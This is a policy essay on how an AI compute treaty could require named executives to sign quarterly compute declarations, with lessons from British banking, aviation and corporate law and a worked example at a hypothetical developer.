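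Penalties under such agreements may also not reach the person who signed. Recent agreements with physician practices set a penalty of $50,000 for each false certification submitted by or on behalf of the practice, according to *Physician Practices that Sign Corporate Integrity Agreements Must Certify, Certify, Certify*. That sum would hurt a small practice, but it would pay for only about ten minutes of Larkfield's 100,000 chips at $3 per chip-hour. An AI law would therefore need larger penalties and would have to impose some of them on the signers.

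### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain has gone furthest in dividing responsibility before anything goes wrong. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019.

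A senior manager needs a regulator's approval before taking up the post, and the firm must submit a statement of responsibilities that sets out what the manager will answer for. Banks and other larger firms also keep a map showing how all the statements fit together. The rules list certain responsibilities, such as protecting the firm against financial crime, and the firm must assign each one that applies to a named senior manager. Regulators can therefore look for unassigned responsibilities before something goes wrong.

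Firms may share a responsibility between two people only for a good reason, such as a job share. By default, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, holds each person who shares a senior post accountable for all of the post's responsibilities. This resembles Holmstrom's remedy, since neither person can expect to bear only half of the blame.

The regulators can penalise the senior manager responsible for an area if the firm breaks a rule there and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but in 2016, before that plan took effect, it put the burden of proof on the regulators. Managers still have a reason to keep records, because these are their best evidence if a regulator accuses them of doing too little.

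The evidence on the regime's effects is favourable but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving individuals' behaviour. Firms may have been reluctant to tell their own regulator otherwise, and the survey could not show how they would have behaved without the regime. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed to cut the paperwork and speed up approvals while keeping the main duties.

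Public penalties against senior managers have been rare. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. That case concerned his own conduct, so it is weak evidence of how the regime treats a manager whose department fails.

The case of Carlos Abarca is closer to an AI declaration. Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank whose move to a new computer system in 2018 left many customers unable to use their accounts. A supplier had assured the bank that it was ready for the move. In 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 for not doing enough to ensure that the bank managed this supplier properly, which included testing the supplier's assurance. The regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million. A head of compute who accepted a cloud supplier's chip count without testing it could face a similar complaint.

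A statement of responsibilities is not a certification, because the manager does not vouch for any facts about the firm. The British example therefore supports assigning responsibility this way, but it is not evidence about whether signed declarations are accurate. An AI law could still require each developer to file a map of who is responsible for every site, every subsidiary's chips and every model's cumulative total. If Larkfield had filed one before its first declaration, the regulator could have seen then that nobody was responsible for the model totals.

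## Writing the signature clause and running a certification cycle

An implementing law has to identify a signer at every developer, including those whose officers have unusual titles or would rather not sign. The drafter can name a title, such as chief executive, or describe what the signer must be able to do.

### A title or a function

Titles are easy to look up, but companies choose them and can change them. If the law named the chief technology officer, Larkfield could leave the post empty or give the title to an engineer who never sees the run register. If it named the chief executive, a founder could pass the title to an administrator and go on deciding which models to train. Defining the signatory by function covers both cases, though it leaves more room for legal dispute.

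American air pollution rules combine the two methods. eCFR's *§ 70.2 Definitions* lists who can be the "responsible official" who certifies a company's permit documents. The list includes a president, secretary, treasurer, or vice-president who runs a main part of the business. It also includes "any other person who performs similar policy or decision-making functions", so a company can't escape the duty by inventing a title.

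The drawback is that the company can choose anyone on the list, even a vice-president in charge of sales who knows nothing about emissions. These officers can also delegate the job to a facility's manager if the facility has more than 250 staff, if its yearly sales or spending exceed $25 million in 1980 dollars (roughly $100 million today), or if the regulator approves in advance. Larkfield's forgotten site with 5,000 chips would cost about $131 million a year at $3 per chip-hour, so its manager could sign for it. An AI law should not copy this delegation rule, because nobody would then certify the whole company.

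Civil aviation has a stricter definition. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets safety management standards for airlines, airports and aircraft makers in Annex 19 to its founding convention. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), which became applicable on 26 November 2026, requires each company to identify an "accountable executive" who answers for its safety management system "irrespective of other functions".

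The American version, as given in LegalFix's *Designation and responsibilities of required safety management personnel*, requires the executive to have final authority over operations, control their funding and staff, and keep ultimate responsibility for the operations' safety. Regulators kept this approach when they amended the rule in 2024, according to the copy on CustomsMobile. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) says the person is typically the chief executive and lists stopping an operation among the executive's powers.

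Aviation's tests lead to one person, so they suit an AI law better than a list. An AI version could define the signer as the individual who, without another officer's consent, can:

- order any training run in the group to stop;
- open the records of every company in the group;
- decide how much the group spends on chips and on the controls over them.

More than one person may appear to qualify. At OpenAI, for example, Greg Brockman runs daily operations while Sam Altman is chief executive. In such cases, the law could require the signature of whoever can overrule the others. The company would then register the signer's name with the national authority, which could object before the first deadline.

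The aviation example helps only with choosing who should sign. An accountable executive signs the company's safety policy, which is a promise about how the company will behave, so the example is not evidence that declarations are more accurate when an executive certifies them.

### Equivalents in China, Japan and the United States

Chinese companies already have an officer, the legal representative, who acts for them in law. Under the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), this officer must be a director or manager who carries out the company's affairs, and is named in the company's public registration. Previously, only the chairman or general manager of a limited liability company could hold the post, according to CBBC, a British-Chinese business group. CBBC thinks the new wording may end foreign-owned companies' habit of naming somebody overseas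 just to fill the position.

A Chinese developer could still choose as its legal representative a director who has no say over its chips. Its articles of association can also limit the representative's powers. Those limits do not affect outsiders who deal with the company in good faith, but they apply within the company, so the representative might be able to bind it with a signature but be unable to stop a training run. The implementing law should presume that the legal representative signs, but require someone else to sign instead if that person meets the functional definition.

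Japan's nearest equivalent is the representative director, who has authority over all of a company's business. A company can have several, and the chair and the president may both hold the office. Companies with a particular committee structure have representative executive officers instead. A Japanese law that required only the signature of "a representative director" would let a company with several choose which one signs, so it too would need the functional test.

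In the United States, state company law largely lets each company choose its officers' titles. The "principal executive officer" in securities law is close to what an AI law needs, but the duty to certify accounts doesn't reach developers that have no public investors. US law would therefore have to rely mainly on the functional definition to identify the signer. If the treaty contained the definition, each country could name the office that normally meets it, and signers in different countries would have similar authority.

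### Alternates, vacancies and departures

The company should register one alternate when it registers the signer. The alternate could sign if the signer was ill or unreachable, but not if the signer had refused. Otherwise the company could get round a refusal by sending the signer on leave.

The signature clause needs a separate rule for vacancies. When a Chinese company's legal representative resigns as director or manager, they automatically cease to be legal representative, and the company has 30 days to appoint a successor. Freshfields' *New company law in China* explains that the rule addresses legal representatives' fear of being stuck in the post, with its personal liabilities, if the company never named anyone else. In Japan, by contrast, if a resignation leaves a company with no representative director, the person who resigned generally keeps the duties until a successor takes over.

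Japan's rule ensures that somebody can always sign, but that person may already have lost access to the records. Under China's rule, a deadline could fall in the 30-day gap. An AI law could instead require whoever is running the company to sign, even as interim chief executive, as Colette Kress became at Nvidia. If nobody was running the company, the alternate would sign. The deadline would stay the same in either case.

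A signer or head of compute who leaves during the quarter takes knowledge with him, so he should have to write a handover statement covering the period up to his last day. It would list open questions, contracts not yet in the inventory, and any figure he doubts. By contrast, when a Chinese company changes its legal representative, the new one signs the registration form and the old one need not add anything.

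A handover statement from Sachin Katti, for example, would have covered 46 of the 92 days in the fourth quarter of 2026, because his last day as OpenAI's compute chief was 15 November. His successor could have relied on the statement for those days unless he had reason to doubt it. If a departing officer refused to write one, the company would have to tell the authority, which could interview the officer while he still remembered the details.

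### What the signer can delegate

Under ICAO's rules, an executive can delegate responsibilities but not accountability. A chief executive may leave the daily running of the safety system to others, but must make sure it has enough money and staff. By analogy, the signer of an AI declaration could leave the counting, reconciliation and drafting to staff. The signer would still have to read the result himself, question the people who produced it, and decide whether any remaining gap was serious enough to report.

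The authority to accept a gap should depend on its size. Under the same manual, junior managers can accept risks up to a set level, and larger ones go to people with more authority. With a treaty threshold of 10^26 operations, a site manager might accept an unexplained gap of up to 10^23 operations, and the treaty compliance officer one of up to 10^24, which is 1 per cent of the threshold. Anything larger would go to the signer. Staff would also have to add up the small gaps, because a hundred gaps of 10^23 operations make 10^25.

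### Sub-certifications

American aviation rules support the accountable executive with a second layer of managers. CustomsMobile's *Safety accountability and authority* shows that each manager is responsible for safety processes in his own area and for advising the executive on the system's performance. An AI developer's sub-certifications would serve a similar purpose, and should come from everyone who controls chips or decides how to use them, including site managers, the finance staff who manage cloud contracts, run leads, managers with flexible pools of compute, and heads of subsidiaries.

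A useful sub-certification contains numbers, because a statement like "My department complied with the agreement" gives the signer nothing to compare. A site manager could state how many chips he had on the first and last day of the quarter, how many arrived or left, how much power they drew, and which records he used. He should also list anything he could not confirm. An offence of misleading the signer would cover deliberate lies, and the employer could deal with honest mistakes.

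Some overlap in duties is useful for a declaration, although ICAO advises companies to minimise both overlaps and gaps when they divide safety duties. If a cluster engineer and a run lead each report how many operations the same job used, a difference between their figures can reveal a mistake or a lie.

Too many layers of sub-certification would keep problems from reaching the signer, because every manager in the chain can leave out bad news. Suppose each manager passes on four problems in five. With one manager between the engineer and the signer, the signer hears of 80 per cent of the problems, but with three, only about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Sending a copy of every exception straight to the treaty compliance officer would avoid these losses without changing anyone's reporting line.

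### The signer's file

The signer should keep a file of what he relied on: the reconciliation he read, the sub-certifications, his questions and the answers, and the names of outsiders who supplied records. SB 1047 would have required the signer to describe his inquiry to the Attorney General. With a full file, an inspector can also compare that description with the documents.

The law must also set a retention period for the file. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final text of SB 1047, required developers to keep safety protocols for as long as the model was available, plus five years. A treaty needs a fixed period instead, such as seven years from the filing, because some covered runs never lead to a release.

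A signer in trouble might be tempted to alter the file later in their own favor. To guard against this, the company could send the authority a hash of the file on the day it submits the declaration. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anybody edits even one letter. The authority could later detect alterations without having held the company's secrets in the meantime.

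### Model wording

The three texts below are the author's own drafts, and no legislature has adopted or tested them. The first is for a signer who certifies the whole declaration, normally the chief executive.

> I can order any training run in this group to stop. I have read the declaration for the quarter ending [date] and the reconciliation behind it. I have questioned the head of compute, the head of research and the treaty compliance officer about every unexplained difference above [10^24] operations. The compute inventory is complete, and the operations stated for each declared run are correct within [3] per cent. To my knowledge after that inquiry, the run register is complete, every covered run kept within the limits, no undeclared covered run took place, and our controls worked. Annex A lists my exceptions and the largest number of operations each could conceal. Nobody has pressed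 me to sign or to omit anything. I know that it is a crime to sign this statement if I know it to be false.

In the first sentence, the signer confirms his own authority, and an inspector can test that claim by asking the engineers whose orders they would follow. Only the statements about the inventory and the declared runs are unqualified, because the company can measure both.

A head of compute who signs for one domain could use this text:

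> During the quarter the group owned or rented [number] chips at the sites in Annex B, and these chips performed [number] operations. I calculated the number of operations from the utilisation rate we use for our own planning, and compared it with invoices, delivery records and power readings. I have read the head of research's statement. The total for the uses it lists differs from mine by [number] operations. I [can / cannot] explain the difference, and Annex C gives the reasons.

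Without the second paragraph, both signers could make truthful statements and still leave a gap that neither mentions. A matching statement by the head of research would list every model's cumulative total, including training by other departments.

The last draft is a refusal notice:

> I decline to sign the [whole declaration / statement for my domain] for the quarter ending [date]. I doubt the figure [figure] because [reason]. [Record] would settle the question. [Name] holds it, and I requested it on [date]. If I am right, the error could conceal up to [number] operations. I am sending this notice to the national authority and the outside directors today.

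An officer should be able to write the notice in an hour without a lawyer, since he may have to do it on the day of the deadline. He doesn't have to accuse anyone in it. The date of his request matters because it shows whether he raised the problem in time for the company to solve it.

### One quarter at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield has a treaty compliance officer, and the treaty requires advance clearance for any run expected to exceed a threshold of 10^26 operations. The quarter ends on 31 March and the declaration is due on 30 April. The table shows two ways to assign the signing. In the first, the chief executive signs for everything. In the second, three officers sign instead. The heads of compute and research sign for their own domains, and the compliance officer signs for the reconciliation and each model's total.

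| Date | Step | Chief executive signs alone | Split by domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Data freeze | Compliance staff copy the logs, invoices and power readings at midnight | The heads of compute and research each copy their own records at midnight |
| 1–8 April | Sub-certifications | 40 managers send theirs to the compliance officer | Managers send theirs to the head of compute or research, with a copy to the compliance officer |
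| 9–12 April | Reconciliation | Compliance staff compare the chips' work with its uses | The same staff compare the two heads' figures |
| 13 April | Discovery | The compliance officer tells the chief executive about the gap | The compliance officer tells both heads |
| 13–21 April | Inquiry | The chief executive orders managers to answer; compliance staff question them | The head of compute traces the jobs; the head of research questions the teams |
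| 22 April | Decision | The chief executive corrects, qualifies or refuses | Each officer decides for his own statement |
| 28 April | Signature | The chief executive signs | The three officers read one another's statements and sign |
| 30 April | Deadline | The company files | The company files |

The data freeze gives everyone the same cut-off. If the head of compute stopped counting a day later than the head of research, Larkfield's chips would add about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to one side of the reconciliation, enough to start a pointless inquiry. Staff can correct the frozen records only by adding a dated note.

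By 12 April the compliance staff know that the chips performed 3.1 × 10^26 operations and that the register and other declared uses account for 2.8 × 10^26. The unexplained 0.3 × 10^26 is too small to be a covered run by itself, but it could be the end of a run that began in an earlier quarter, or extra training for a model already in the register.

Engineers trace 0.18 × 10^26 to jobs that tested finished models and lost their labels in a software update. The other 0.12 × 10^26 comes from two managers' flexible pools, which ran jobs labelled "evaluation" for nearly the whole quarter. Each of these "evaluation" jobs started from a saved copy of a model that the register lists at 0.93 × 10^26. If the jobs trained that model further, its total is 1.05 × 10^26, and Larkfield has carried out a covered run without clearance.

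What happens on 22 April depends on what the inquiry has found.

If the saved copies show that all the jobs were training, Larkfield should correct the declaration. The corrected version would list the model at 1.05 × 10^26 and report the missing clearance. The chief executive could then sign honestly, noting the breach in Annex A, because a declaration that admits a breach can still be true. Managers who confuse a breach with a false declaration may hide the breach to protect the signer, and so put him in danger.

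Suppose instead that somebody has deleted part of the logs. The engineers can show that 0.05 × 10^26 was training, but cannot tell what the other 0.07 × 10^26 was for. The model's total is therefore between 0.98 × 10^26 and 1.05 × 10^26, a range that includes the threshold. The signer should qualify the certification by stating the whole range, naming the missing logs, and explaining how the company is trying to recover the information. The authority could treat the model as covered until Larkfield proved otherwise.

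Refusing to sign is meant for a signer who cannot get an honest statement filed. Suppose the head of research will not hand over the saved copies, and the chief executive wants to keep the "evaluation" label. Under the split, the compliance officer can refuse to sign for the model's total, and Larkfield then has to file with that figure marked as disputed.

A single signer makes this harder because only the chief executive, who wants the false label, is entitled to refuse. The law should therefore also let the compliance officer and anyone who provides a sub-certification send the refusal notice, even though they do not sign the declaration.

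If Larkfield learned of the extra training only in June, it should have to file a correction within a fixed period of discovering it, such as ten days. Whoever held the post in June would sign the correction. The April signer's file would show whether he could reasonably have found the problem at the time.

### Signs of failure

Certification can become a routine in which everyone signs without checking. An inspector can often see this in the company's records before finding an error in the declaration.

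| Sign | How an inspector would see it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical sub-certifications each quarter | Software compares the texts, and the inspector checks unchanged figures against deliveries and power bills | A small site where nothing changed |
| A signer without access to the systems | Access logs show that he had no account or never opened the reconciliation | He read a printed copy, and the file contains his notes |
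| Rapid turnover | The authority's register shows three signers in four quarters | Illness or a merger |
| A signer two levels below whoever allocates compute | The organisation chart, checked against emails that assign chips | A reorganisation during the quarter |
| Unexplained operations always just below the reporting limit | A chart of the remainders over several quarters | None that is likely to last a year |
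| Sub-certifications dated after the certification | File dates and the hash sent to the authority | A late correction with a dated note |

Aviation regulators already use some of these signs. ICAO suggests that they consider the turnover and competence of the accountable executive and the safety manager, along with earlier audit results, when deciding how often to inspect a company. AI inspectors could similarly move up a company's next inspection if they saw a suspicious pattern, but the pattern would not by itself be a violation.

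A long run of certifications without exceptions is also suspicious. Suppose each of Larkfield's 40 sub-certifiers independently has a 5 per cent chance of finding something to report in any given quarter. The chance that none of them finds anything in one quarter is 0.95^40, or about 13 per cent, so one clean quarter means little. Over four quarters, the chance falls to 0.95^160, or about 1 in 3,700. Inspectors who see a clean year should ask some of the sub-certifiers what they checked.

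The signer's place in the hierarchy is harder to judge from documents. A company can draw an organization chart in which the signer reports to the chief executive, even though someone else decides who gets chips. The inspector could pick three large jobs from the scheduler's log and ask who approved each one. If all the approvals came from someone the signer could not overrule, the company registered the wrong signer.

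### Small developers, divisions and state-controlled firms

A small developer could not run Larkfield's cycle and would gain little from trying. ICAO's *Safety Management* (2013), the first edition of Annex 19, scaled each company's safety system to its size and the complexity of its work. For AI developers, the number of chips is a better measure of size than the number of staff. At Larkfield's speed and utilisation, about 8,000 chips can perform 10^26 operations in a year.

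If a developer has fewer chips than some limit, such as half the number needed for a covered run in a year, its chief executive could sign one short annual statement giving the number of chips and each model's cumulative total. There would be no sub-certifications, because the chief executive of a company with 30 employees can talk to everyone who starts training runs. Cloud suppliers would send their invoices directly to the authority as an outside check. A company that rented more chips and crossed the limit would begin the quarterly cycle at once, not the following year.

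Small companies also combine jobs. The amended text of Annex 19 lets a safety manager have other duties if they create no conflict of interest. If a developer's founder both trains the models and buys the chips, every arrangement creates a conflict. An outside accountant could compare the invoices with the declared chips at a price a small company could afford.

When an AI developer is a division of a large group, a single officer at the company that controls all the divisions would sign, and each division's head would give a sub-certification. Similarly, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) prefers a single accountable executive when one legal entity holds several safety approvals. If that is impossible, the company can have one for each approval but must define how they coordinate.

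Some groups may try to avoid the duty by moving chips into a company with no obvious link to the developer. The final text of SB 1047 required courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliates had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and the structure would frustrate penalties or other remedies. That provision would help a court collect a penalty years later, but a certification needs to cover the right companies from the first quarter. Defining the group by common control would ensure that it does.

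State-controlled firms are the hardest case, because an official outside the company may be able to order a training run or keep a data centre out of the inventory. The American air permit rules require a public agency's principal executive officer or ranking elected official to sign. That rule suits an agency that runs its own plant, but the head of a state-controlled developer may have to obey a ministry. China's Company Law also provides for a Communist Party organisation within companies, so an inspector would have to look beyond the legal representative to learn who makes the decisions.

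The firm's top officer should still sign, since he can find out more about the chips and runs than a minister can. A senior official from the body that controls the firm could add a second statement, saying that the body has given no instruction to omit anything and listing any sites the treaty lets the state exclude for national security. If the official refused to sign, the other parties would at least know where to direct their questions. If the official signed a false statement, his own government would probably not prosecute him, so for these firms the other parties would have to rely more on inspectors than on the signature.
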